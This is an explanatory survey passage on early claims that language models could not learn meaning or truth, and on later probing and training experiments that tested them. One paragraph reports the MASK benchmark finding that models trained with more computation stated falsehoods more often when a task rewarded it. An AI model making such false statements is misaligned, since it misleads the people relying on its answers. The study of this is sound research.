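# Early arguments that language models could not be truthful, and how they fared

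## What was claimed, and about which systems

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Nearly all the chatbots now in wide use began as language models. Between about 2019 and 2022, when the best-known examples were OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, several computer scientists, linguists and philosophers argued that training on prediction alone could never enable a system to tell what is true, or to work out what follows from its training text. Some thought this would hold for a model of any size, after any amount of training. They disagreed about why, and some of their claims contradict each other.

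### Predicting the next token

Before training, developers cut a large body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The training program then feeds the model the start of a passage, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (GPT-3's has 50,257), and the program checks how much probability went to the token that came next in the passage. The penalty is the log loss:

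loss = −ln p

Here p is the probability the model assigned to the token that appeared. The loss is 0 when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. After each batch of passages, the program slightly changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, in the direction that would have reduced the loss.

Suppose a half-trained model is given the opening "The capital of Turkey is" and assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Ankara", which is true, 0.3 to "Istanbul", which is false, and 0.1 to everything else combined. If the passage continues with "Ankara", the loss is −ln 0.6, about 0.51. If the writer mistakenly put "Istanbul", the loss is −ln 0.3, about 1.20, and training makes the false continuation more probable. Now suppose the opening appears ten times in the training text, seven times with "Ankara" and three times with "Istanbul", and nothing else in the passages distinguishes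 the two groups. A model gets the lowest possible average loss, about 0.61, by assigning 0.7 to "Ankara" and 0.3 to "Istanbul". Assigning 0.99 to "Ankara" and 0.01 to "Istanbul" would give an average loss of about 1.39.

So the formula has no term for truth. It is harder to tell whether truth has an indirect influence, since real passages differ in ways that give some indication of how far to trust them.

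A model that has had only this training is a base model. To produce text with one, software draws a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the passage, and runs the model again on the longer passage. A base model may continue a question with another question or an advertisement instead of an answer, because questions on the web are often followed by these.

Post-training is any later training that developers use to shape how the model responds, using example answers, human ratings or problems with checkable solutions. In one common version, described in Communications of the ACM, a large team of people scores the base model's responses to many prompts. A second network learns to predict those scores, and developers use its predictions to train the base model. A milder kind of further training already existed in 2019. *The Next Word* (Seabrook, 2019), a New Yorker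 article, describes how OpenAI further trained GPT-2 on the magazine's non-fiction since 2007. The training took less than an hour, and the model picked up the house style, but it also produced convincing quotations that nobody had spoken. This second round was still next-token prediction on a narrower set of texts, and nobody marked the model's answers right or wrong.

An argument about what prediction alone cannot do applies directly only to base models. It doesn't cover further training in which people rate or check a model's answers.

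### Looking inside a model

A language model processes text in stages called layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. To test whether the activations contain information about some property of a sentence, researchers can train a linear probe, a very simple classifier that predicts that property from the activations.

To find a truth direction, a researcher collects a few thousand short statements and labels each one true or false. They run every statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, so that each statement becomes a list of numbers, a. They then fit a set of weights w and a constant b so that the weighted sum w·a + b is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. Finally, they test the same weights on statements not used in the fitting. If the weights still separate true from false, then w picks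 out a truth direction, a line through the space of activations along which true and false statements separate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study of this design on Llama-3-8B, an openly available model from Meta.

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to see what each layer of a neural network contributes. The probe is separate from the network, and fitting it does not change the network.

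A failed probe does not show that the information is missing, since, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, information can be present in a form that no weighted sum will extract. When a probe succeeds, it shows that an outside observer can decode the property, but the model might not use it to compute its output. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) look back on a productive period of probing work between 2016 and 2019 and urge caution about what can be concluded from the mere presence of information.

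### Accuracy, truthfulness, honesty, calibration

The early critics wrote mostly about "understanding", "meaning" and "truth-telling". Later researchers needed more precise terms, four of which are easily confused. Factual accuracy is the share of a model's answers that are correct. Truthfulness means avoiding false assertions, either by answering correctly or by declining to answer. Honesty means asserting only what the model itself represents as true, whether or not it is true. Calibration is how closely the confidence a model states or implies matches how often its answers are right.

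A model might have picked up the common mistake that Istanbul is the capital of Turkey. If it answers "Istanbul" when asked for the capital, it is inaccurate and untruthful but honest. If it answers "Ankara" only because the user has clearly shown that they want that answer, it is accurate and truthful but dishonest. If it answers "I don't know", it gains no accuracy and asserts nothing false about Turkey, but whether the reply is honest is debatable because the model does have an answer stored.

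Calibration cannot be judged from a single answer. Suppose the model attaches 70 per cent confidence to each of a hundred answers, and seventy are right. It is well calibrated, even if the Istanbul answer is among the hundred. A second model that gets the same seventy right but attaches 99 per cent confidence to every answer is equally accurate but badly calibrated.

Honesty is hard to measure because researchers have to find out what the model represents as true. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that the concept has no operational definition where they have no way of doing this. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) infer a model's beliefs from its behaviour alone. They ask a model about a fact several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as its belief. Then they put the model in a situation that rewards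 a false statement, such as drafting a press release, and compare what it says with that belief.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60). Evidence about one of the four properties is therefore weak evidence about the others.

### Arguments from principle

An in-principle argument concludes that a kind of system can never do something because of its nature, no matter how large it is or how long it trains. A report that a current model fails a test is a much narrower claim. For example, GPT-2 scored about 20.6 per cent on a pilot benchmark of everyday reasoning that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus presented in December 2019. Nothing about GPT-2's successors follows from that score alone.

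Sobieszek and Price (2022), writing about GPT-3, distinguished more sharply than anyone else in the period between failures that come from a necessary limit and those that come from a shortage of data or a badly worded prompt. Earlier critics had set the model trick questions and recorded its mistakes. Sobieszek and Price objected that such tests, being judgements after the fact, cannot be used to tell the two kinds of failure apart. They looked instead for limits that would also apply to GPT-4 and even to an infinitely trained model of the same type. They proposed three, the last being that such a model cannot reliably produce text that is true of the actual world.

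The two kinds of claim also go wrong in different ways. A report of a model's failure becomes out of date when a better model succeeds, but it remains true. An argument that a certain kind of system can't do something in principle must have a mistaken premise if even one system of that kind does it. But if the argument concerns systems trained only to predict text, and the system that succeeds has also learned from images or human ratings, a defender can fairly reply that the argument never covered it. The more systems the defender excludes this way, the less people can learn from the argument about the AI that is actually built.

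### The claims, 2019 to 2022

The period opened with a claim in favor of language models. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. In a lecture that March, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that if such a machine had enough data and computing power to predict the next word perfectly, "that would be the equivalent of understanding". When Seabrook asked about the remark some months later, Sutskever softened it. He said that he had used "understanding" informally and that nobody really knows what it means for a system to understand something. He meant that a system that predicts well enough ought to understand, and that one that predicts less well will understand incompletely.

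This is also an argument from principle, and it has the same weakness as some rival arguments. No real system predicts perfectly, so anyone who holds the view can attribute any failure to prediction that is not yet good enough.

Marcus answered him in 2020 in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient. He wrote that prediction is only one component of comprehension. A reader also has to keep track of who did what, where and when, and GPT-2 could not. He blamed its lack of built-in structure. He shares the linguist Noam Chomsky's view that human intelligence starts from innate frameworks for things like grammar, objects, space and causality, and GPT-2 had almost none of these. He treated the model as a huge experiment on John Locke's rival idea that experience alone is enough, and reported that the experiment had failed "so far". That phrase limits his verdict to the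 evidence at the time, but elsewhere in the essay he wrote that GPT-2's central fault "precludes" both understanding and reasoning, which sounds more final.

*Climbing towards NLU*, published in July 2020 by the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020), made the purest in-principle argument. Its examples were GPT-2 and BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in missing words, although OpenAI had described GPT-3 two months earlier. Bender and Koller defined meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which lies outside language. They argued that text supplies only one side of that relation, so a system trained on text alone cannot learn it, however much text it is given. They illustrated the point with an octopus eavesdropping on an undersea cable. Their conclusion covers systems trained only to predict strings. They said explicitly that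 it does not apply to a system trained further on, say, reading-comprehension questions, where the data indicate how one piece of text bears on another.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an August essay for MIT Technology Review, Marcus and Davis (2020) reported that it still failed at everyday physical, social and biological reasoning. OpenAI had not given them research access, so a colleague ran a small set of prompts for them. From these failures they concluded that the model learns correlations between words, "and nothing more". The failures were real, but a handful of prompts cannot support such a broad conclusion, which depends mostly on their account of what text prediction is.

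Two years later, the discussion was often still about GPT-3. Sobieszek and Price used it to argue that such systems handle more than grammar. They pointed to its ability to translate and to write computer code from a plain English description, tasks they said require some competence with meaning. But they denied that it could tell the truth.

In August 2022, after a Google engineer had declared the company's chatbot LaMDA to be a person, the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, published *AI and the limits of language*. They argued that language models are limited by language itself, which carries only a small part of human knowledge. A system trained on language alone, they wrote, would never approximate human intelligence, even if training went on "until the heat death of the universe". They still credited such models with "some genuine understanding",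 including the ability to solve word problems and logic puzzles. LaMDA was not a pure example of the systems they described, because Google had trained it further on dialogue.

These critics disagreed about what language models lacked. Marcus called it "absurd" to excuse GPT-2 because it had seen no images, since people understand things from text alone all the time. His example was the six-word story about unworn baby shoes that is sometimes attributed to Hemingway. If he is right, adding cameras will not be enough to bring a language model to a human level. Browning and LeCun thought that training only on text was precisely the problem, and that a reader follows such a story only by drawing on experience outside text. If they are right, adding innate structure to a text-only system will not be enough either.

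Bender and Koller clearly disagree with Sobieszek and Price about whether a text predictor captures any meaning. A model that handled meaning well would be evidence against Bender and Koller's claim, but not against Sobieszek and Price's claim about truth.

Researchers in the field were also divided. A 2022 survey, cited in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023), asked specialists in language processing whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some nontrivial sense". Of the 480 who answered, 51 per cent agreed and 49 per cent disagreed.

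## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller formally defined meaning as the set of all pairs (e, i), where e is an expression, such as "Open the window!", and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. They defined understanding as working out i from e. They also defined conventional meaning, the part that stays the same across all uses of an expression. It pairs each expression with something that can be tested for truth against a model of the world.

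The argument needs two more premises: a language model's training data contain only expressions, and no learner can work out a relation from data about only one side of it.

Most of the later dispute concerns the premise about one-sided data. People choose their words to fit what they mean, so text carries traces of that meaning. Bender and Koller accepted this and called what a text-trained system learns a "reflection" of speakers' intents, but they denied that the system could recover the intents from it.

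In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are each alone on an island and exchange messages over an undersea cable. An octopus that is good at finding statistical patterns taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", a phrase B used in similar-looking exchanges, and A may well accept it. Then a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus must fail here because it can't connect "bear" or "stick" to anything in the world.

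Giving useful advice in the bear story takes inventiveness and some knowledge of bears, as well as a grasp of the words. The computer scientist Anders Søgaard objected that plenty of fluent English speakers could not help with a catapult either. But Bender and Koller also gave two narrower cases. In one, a model of any type trains for any length of time on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. It sees no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and must then run a program. In the other, a model gets English text and many photographs, with nothing to link the two, and must say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller called both tests "ridiculous" and said that this was their point, because the training data lack what the tasks require.

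"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) also cited evidence from child development, such as a finding that Dutch children who watched German television did not learn German from it. Such evidence is informative about children, but it doesn't show that a very different learner, with vastly more text, would fail too.

### Predictions and concessions

Forty years earlier, in his Chinese Room argument, the philosopher John Searle had assumed that a symbol-shuffling system could pass for a Chinese speaker, but denied that it would understand Chinese. Bender and Koller went further, predicting that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". Test results can therefore count against their argument, though the word "sufficiently" lets a defender reply that any test a model has passed was not sensitive enough.

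One of their predictions had no such qualification. They asked GPT-2 five times to continue the words "Three plus five equals". It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". The claim about pure LMs was already false when the paper appeared. GPT-3, trained only on next-token prediction, had scored 100 per cent on two-digit addition in OpenAI's tests when given a few worked examples in the prompt.

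Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2 the bear emergency as a prompt, and one continuation was to punch the bear and then run to the store. In 2023, Søgaard reported that language models gave decent advice about both bears and catapults.

Bender and Koller also named cases that might count against their claim or that fell outside it. One was inference data in which people have labelled whether one sentence follows from another. Like reading-comprehension questions, such data supply more than form.

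Another was unit tests, short pieces of code that specify what a program should output for a given input. The Java code on GitHub contains many of them. They allowed that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them. Later experiments on programs, described below, are evidence against that condition.

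Bender and Koller's boldest concession concerned translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages, with no translated pairs. If these ever matched systems trained on translations, the result would seem to contradict the thesis. But Bender and Koller added that accurate translation might not require understanding, which makes this a weak test, since they could read the result either way. The later record doesn't settle the question. General language models came to translate well, but the web text they learn from includes passages printed next to their translations, so they don't meet the condition.

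### The object on the pushed table

Browning and LeCun complained about how much text leaves out. LeCun had given his best-known example in a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. If someone pushes a table with an object on it, everyone can see that the object will move too. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," LeCun said, so even a "GPT 5000" is "never going to learn about this."

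The example assumes that no text contains the information and that a model can learn only physical facts that some text states. The first assumption is doubtful, since physics textbooks discuss friction between an object and a moving surface, and stories often mention trays, carts and ships' tables. The second is false if a model can combine what it has learned from different passages, a question discussed in a later section.

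Current chatbots answer LeCun's question correctly, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Transcripts of the interview are online, so models can learn the example and its answer from them. Many chatbots have also trained on images and human ratings.

A blog essay, *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*, guarded against this kind of leak. It gave an advanced version of GPT-3 the same everyday questions, word for word, that Marcus had put to GPT-2. It then tried similar questions, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand, and found no sign that it had. The essay concluded that larger models overcome such failures. A few informal questions can't measure how much physics a model learns from text, but they are evidence against treating these failures as permanent. LeCun's broader claim, that text holds only a tiny part of what we need to know about the world, may well be right, but text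 could still hold enough to answer the table question and many others like it.

### Entailment from an ideal language model

The most direct challenge to the premise about one-sided data was a proof in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022). Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen studied entailment, which is one component of meaning. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is true. For example, "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat", but not the other way round. They asked whether an observer could determine which sentences entail which from the probabilities of an ideal language model, one that has learned exactly how likely every text is.

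They began with very simple speakers, who choose at random, with equal chances, among the sentences they believe. Let p(xy) be the probability that a text starts with x followed by y. Then:

x entails y if and only if p(xy) = p(xx)

Suppose, for example, that John is equally likely to have no cats, one, two or three. A speaker who knows the number can only say A ("John has at least one cat"), say B ("John has at least two cats") or stop. If John has no cats, the speaker stops. If he has one, the speaker says A or stops, each with probability 1/2. If he has two or three, the speaker says A, says B or stops, each with probability 1/3.

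- The probability of B followed by A is 1/2 × 1/9, or about 0.056. The probability of B followed by B is the same, so B entails A.
- The probability of A followed by B is also about 0.056. The probability of A followed by A is 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/9, or about 0.118, so A does not entail B.

The second pair differs because a speaker who knows that John has exactly one cat can repeat A but cannot add B. Someone who knew these probabilities but no English could tell which sentence follows from the other.

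Real people don't pick true sentences at random, so Merrill and colleagues moved on to speakers modelled on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation. These speakers try to tell the listener a lot in few words. The probability that such a speaker produces a text is proportional to exp(αI − c), where I is the information the text gives the listener, c is its cost (its length, say) and α is the weight the speaker puts on being informative. With $ for the end of the text, the test becomes:

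x entails y if and only if p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

Each side compares the chance that the speaker says y next with the chance that the speaker stops. On the right, the speaker has just said y, so repeating it would be completely redundant. If adding y after x is exactly as redundant, then x had already conveyed y.

These speakers need only believe what they say, so honest mistakes in the training text do no harm. For the same reason, the test can show which sentences follow from others, but not which are true. The most questionable assumption is that listeners take in everything the first time, so a cooperative speaker never gains by repeating anything. Merrill and colleagues acknowledged that real speech doesn't work this way.

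The assumption that the model is ideal also matters. To estimate the probabilities by counting, a researcher would need about 10^10 sentences for sentences of four words, roughly the number in GPT-3's training data, and about 10^17 for sentences of ten words. A neural model can estimate the probability of a sentence absent from its training data, but the formula relies on p(yy), the probability of the same sentence appearing twice in a row. People so rarely write this way that training does little to correct errors in that estimate.

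In 2022 this objection to real models was theoretical. Merrill, Wu and colleagues then ran the test on models from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024), using standard collections of sentence pairs. The scores separated entailed from non-entailed pairs better than chance, but in the opposite direction from the one expected. The theory predicts that people avoid stating what they have already implied, but the models rated entailed sentences as more likely continuations.

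The team then checked how people write. In books, news, reviews and other web text, about 2 to 19 sentences in every thousand followed from the five sentences before them. Ideal Gricean speakers would produce at most about one such sentence in a hundred thousand. People write redundantly, for instance when they explain things.

So the original formula is wrong for most human text, though it did hold for pairs where entailment depends on "and" or "or". And if researchers need labelled examples to find out whether a high or low score indicates entailment, they have not quite extracted entailment from text alone. The evidence better supports the general idea that predicting text well involves learning something about which sentences follow from which. On the standard collections, models that predicted text more accurately also separated the pairs better, and in the one model that the team followed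 through its training, the separation improved as training went on.

### Programs, board games and maps

Another way to test the premise is to train a model on sequences produced by a hidden process, then look for that process in the model's activations. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) comes closest to the Java case. Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs in Karel, a teaching language in which short programs steer a robot around a grid. Before each program, the training text showed five starting grids and the grids that the program turned them into, but none of the steps in between. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on this text by next-token prediction. When given new pairs of grids, the model wrote a program that turned each starting grid into its partner 92.4 per cent of the time.

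Jin and Rinard then trained probes on the model's activations as it wrote each instruction, to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. A linear probe scored 63 per cent, and a small neural network with one hidden layer scored 79 per cent. But the probe, rather than the model, might have computed the robot's state. If the activations held only a list of the instructions so far, a powerful enough probe could learn to execute them.

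To find out, they gave the instructions new meanings, so that "turn right" meant "move forward", for example. They recomputed where the robot would have gone and trained new probes on the same activations. If the activations held only a list of instructions, the probes should have scored equally well with either set of meanings. Instead, the one-layer probe's score fell from 79 to 67 per cent. A more powerful probe's score fell only from 82 to 76, so the probe itself probably accounts for part of the original score. The remaining gap is evidence that the model had learned what the instructions do.

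This experiment tests the exception Bender and Koller allowed for code with unit tests, but without their condition that the model be equipped to recognize input-output pairs. It differs from their original Java case, which excluded inputs and outputs. However, every training example put the pairs in the same place and format, which is much more regular than code on GitHub. Whether a model can learn meaning from code without inputs and outputs remains open, and Jin and Rinard mention a 2021 proof that, under strong assumptions, text alone cannot teach the semantics of some programs. But real collections of code contain unit tests, so models trained on them do see some inputs and outputs.

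An earlier experiment bears on Bender and Koller's argument that the octopus could only keep up the pretence without learning meaning by memorizing infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT model on transcripts of Othello, a game in which players flip the opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. The model's vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can move, and the model never saw a board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.

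The researchers repeated the training but left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. This model's error rate on games it could not have seen was 0.02 per cent, so it had not memorized games.

Probes suggested that the model was keeping track of the board. A small neural network could read the state of each square from the model's activations with an error of 1.7 per cent at the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent for an untrained model. When Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe read one disc as the opposite color, the model's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board, which showed that it was using this information.

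Linear probes had done badly, with errors above 20 per cent. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) traced this to the labels. The first team had labelled each square black, white or empty, but the model encodes squares as mine, yours or empty from the point of view of the player to move. With those labels, linear probes work. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All seven learned the layout of the board, and the features they learned were very similar, so the original finding was not limited to one small network.

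An Othello position is easy to reconstruct because a full list of moves determines it, but ordinary writing is patchy and often wrong about the world it describes. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran tens of thousands of names of places, people, artworks and news stories through the Llama-2 base models, which were trained on ordinary writing. They then fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. They scored the probes on names not used in the fitting, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For the largest model, the probes scored 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for places in the United States and 0.84 for the death years of historical figures, but only 0.36 for places within New York City.

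The low New York score shows how uneven such a map can be. Gurnee and Tegmark expected it because most of the schools, churches and housing blocks in that set are obscure, and larger models did score higher.

A probe could produce a decent world map even if the model encoded only which country each place is in, because the probe could learn where the countries are. To check for this, the researchers fitted probes with one country left out, then tested them on that country. They measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to a place's true location than its own predicted position was. Chance would give 0.5. The error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 for left-out countries, and from 0.26 to 0.43 for left-out New York boroughs. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. This is good evidence that the model encodes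 some geography beyond country labels, but poor evidence that it encodes anything like a full map.

### Connecting words to things

A defender of Bender and Koller can accept all of this and still point out that the model had an arrangement of names, which Gurnee and Tegmark connected to the Earth by supplying the real coordinates. Bender and Koller had already said that a network's internal representations do not count as conventional meanings because they lack an interpretation.

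Søgaard replied that the way words relate to one another may be enough to fix their interpretation. People use words to talk about a fairly stable world, so the relations among words come to resemble the relations among things. He imagined a radio that has a one-pixel camera and learns how color words relate to one another from talk shows. If the words and the colors form the same irregular shape, only one way of matching them fits well, and nobody has to point out which color each word names. This would fail if the color words were evenly spaced on a sphere, because many pairings would fit equally well.

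Søgaard tested the resemblance with BERT, which was trained only on text, and a vision model trained on photographs that people had labelled by category. He used some known pairs of images and words to fit a linear map from one model's representations to the other's, then tried it on new images. For about 68 per cent of them, the right word was among the nearest 100 out of 79,059. That is far above chance, and larger language models did better. But Bender and Koller's photograph case does not allow known pairs. Søgaard expects that matching will also be possible without them, but this is still a conjecture. Even if he is right, the match would require images as well as text, though text would contribute more than Bender and Koller allowed.

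### If meaning requires communicative intent

How much of Bender and Koller's argument still holds depends on which of their definitions of meaning one uses. For programming languages, they defined meaning as the relation between a program and what it does to its inputs. Experiments can test whether a model has learned this relation, and the Karel model had learned part of it. Conventional meaning in human language is a harder case, but entailment and geography are at least parts of it, and models trained on text have learned some of both. The claim that text gives no way to learn any of this has failed.

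If meaning is defined in terms of communicative intent, test results may not settle whether a system understands. Suppose a system responds to every request as a person who understood it would. One could say that it must be getting from the expression to the intent, since it acts on the intent every time. Or one could say that it has no understanding, because it shares no world with the speaker and has no intents of its own. No test score could refute this second view, but the view also gives no reason to expect a text-trained system to fail at any particular task. Bender and Koller wanted their argument to predict such failures, as their bear example shows.

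They also warned against confusing a speaker's intent with the truth, since speakers can be mistaken or lie. A model that recovered what every writer meant would still need a way to identify which claims were true.

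## Whether training can separate true text from plausible text

### The modal limit

Sobieszek and Price thought that training could not teach a model to separate true text from plausible text. They called this problem the modal limit, because modal logic deals with what is possible as well as what is actual. They argued that models learn from web text, which mixes accurate reports with mistakes, novels, metaphors and discussions of what might have happened. To predict the next word, a model only has to stay consistent with the passage in front of it. The word "true" doesn't help the model tell these kinds of text apart, because it refers to whatever world the passage describes, so in a detective novel the truth about the murder is what happened in the novel.

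They concluded that no pattern in the text, not even an explicit claim, marks a passage as being about the actual world. A model therefore can't take truth into account as it learns, and instead learns what would be plausible in any of the worlds people write about. Their example was a short biography of the British politician John Prescott, in which GPT-3 gave his birthplace as Hull. He was born in Prestatyn, but he studied in Hull and later represented it in Parliament.

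They also considered training only on factual writing, or labelling which texts are factual. They thought this was impractical because these models owe their success to huge amounts of unlabelled text. They also expected it to fail, partly because they believed that facts do not compress, a claim discussed in a later section.

The early critics were right about the word "true", but their conclusion holds only if nothing else in the text tracks truth either, which is a much stronger claim. That claim is implausible for fiction, because novels and encyclopedias differ in vocabulary, layout and tense, and a model that could not tell them apart would predict both badly. Errors in factual writing are a harder case, since a wrong birthplace reads as naturally in a biography as the right one.

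### Truth as a pattern in text

The main reply is that true and false text differ statistically even when they share a style. Accurate sources agree with one another because they describe the same world, whereas inaccurate sources can be wrong in many different ways. True statements also cluster in documents, because a writer who has been right so far will probably be right in the next sentence. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) calls this idea the truth co-occurrence hypothesis.

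Suppose that the training text comes from two equally common types of source. Statements from careful sources are true 95 per cent of the time, and statements from careless ones 50 per cent of the time. Before reading anything, a model should expect a statement to be true with probability 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 72.5 per cent. After k true statements in a row, the probability that the source is careful is:

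0.95^k / (0.95^k + 0.5^k)

| What the document has said so far | Chance that the source is careful | Chance that the next statement is true |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 72.5% |
| One true statement | 66% | 79% |
| Two true statements | 78% | 85% |
| Three true statements | 87% | 89% |
| One false statement | 9% | 54% |

A model that keeps track of this will predict the text better than one that always assumes 72.5 per cent, so next-token training rewards keeping track of it.

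The calculation assumes that the model can already recognize a true statement, and agreement between sources could make that possible. Suppose a hundred documents name a politician's birthplace. Forty name the right town, and the other sixty name thirty different wrong towns, twice each. Most of the documents are wrong, but the right town is twenty times as common as any other. If all sixty had copied the same mistake, the wrong town would be the most common answer, and a model could not detect the error from the birthplaces alone.

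Ravfogel and colleagues looked for clustering of false events in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each event. About 2.1 per cent of the events were "certain-false". If these were spread at random, two events from the same article would both be certain-false about 0.04 per cent of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09 per cent. This is weaker evidence that false claims cluster than it seems, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. A "certain-false" event may be a strike that the article correctly reports as called off. Some publications are more reliable than others, but these figures do not measure how strongly false claims cluster in training text.

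### The persona hypothesis

Even if true text differs detectably from text that is merely plausible, a model might not learn to use the difference. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that models learn to use it by grouping sources. No single source is right about everything, but many reliable ones share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model can treat these sources as a single "persona", infer whether a passage fits that persona, and continue the passage accordingly.

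Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA model that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. The test questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. They trained Alpaca further on true answers to 80 per cent of the questions and then asked it the remaining 164, which concerned unrelated facts. By human judgement, the share of truthful answers rose from 32 to 58 per cent. When they trained it on false answers instead, the share fell to 7 per cent. Training on ordinary trivia questions did not help.

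Learning that blood type doesn't influence personality can't teach a model about climate, so something more general must have changed, though it may not have been a truthful persona. Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer, so Alpaca may partly have learned to say no. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthful answers rose only from 54 to 59 per cent, which is within the margin of error.

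Their other experiment, on a small model trained from scratch, shows the role of the training text more clearly. The text consisted of equations, each preceded by a symbol for the "agent" that had produced it. Every arithmetic operator had two possible meanings, and the researchers picked one at random to count as true. Some agents appeared with only three of the four operators, and the researchers tested which meaning the model would give the fourth in equations labeled with those agents' symbols.

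In one version of the text, two agents usually used the true meaning of every operator and a third usually used the false one. The model generalized as a reader might, assigning a new agent the true meaning of the fourth operator if the agent had been truthful with the other three, and the false meaning if it had been untruthful. In the other version, each of the three fully observed agents was truthful about a different pair of operators, so there was no truthful group. The model assigned even the most truthful new agent the false meaning of the fourth operator, because the fully observed agent it most resembled used that meaning.

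So next-token training can teach a model to sort its sources by reliability and apply the result to a new topic. This contradicts the claim that a model can't take truth into account as it learns. But the model continued each agent's habits, good or bad, rather than favoring the truth, and would have behaved the same way if the researchers had swapped the labels "true" and "false".

### How a model could come to track truth

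In the arithmetic experiment, the agent symbols gave the model an obvious clue. Ravfogel and colleagues asked whether a model could learn to separate true from false without clues from style or source. Each of their sequences had four parts: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". In 99 per cent of the sequences, both attributes were correct. In the rest, both were picked at random from 512 possibilities.

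A model that does not use the first pair does best by always giving the correct second attribute a probability of about 0.99, which leaves about 0.00002 for each of the others. When a random attribute appears instead, its loss is about 10.8. A model that detects that the first pair is wrong can spread its probability evenly over all 512 attributes, which reduces that loss to about 6.2. Averaged over all the sequences, detecting whether the first pair is true lowers the loss by about 0.06.

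That small benefit was enough for the one-layer model to learn to distinguish true sequences from false ones. Within about 1,000 training batches, it had memorized the correct attributes and predicted them with near certainty, whether the preceding pair was true or false. At around 7,500 batches, a linear probe could suddenly separate true sequences from false ones. At about the same time, the model became less confident about the second attribute when the first was wrong. Both changes happened more slowly when 99.9 per cent of the sequences were true, and neither happened when all of them were.

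Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out the mechanism. The model combines the attribute it has memorized for a subject with the attribute given in the text. The two largely cancel out if they match and leave a larger remainder if they don't. A rescaling step standard in language models then turns this difference in size into a truth direction and makes the next prediction less confident.

To see whether a full-sized model behaves like their small one, Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B sentences about which languages people speak. The correct answer in the next sentence was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. This fits the hypothesis, though they doubt that a full-sized model uses exactly the mechanism they found in the small one.

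In these experiments, the "true" attribute was the one that appeared most often with its subject. The false attributes were random, so no single falsehood was common. If a myth were more common than the fact, the same mechanism would treat the myth as true.

### Scattered errors and consistent ones

The situation is different when correct and incorrect answers are equally common. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some training sets the errors were random, so 6x + 15 − 4x might be simplified to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In others, the wrong solutions to all problems of a given type contained the same mistake, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

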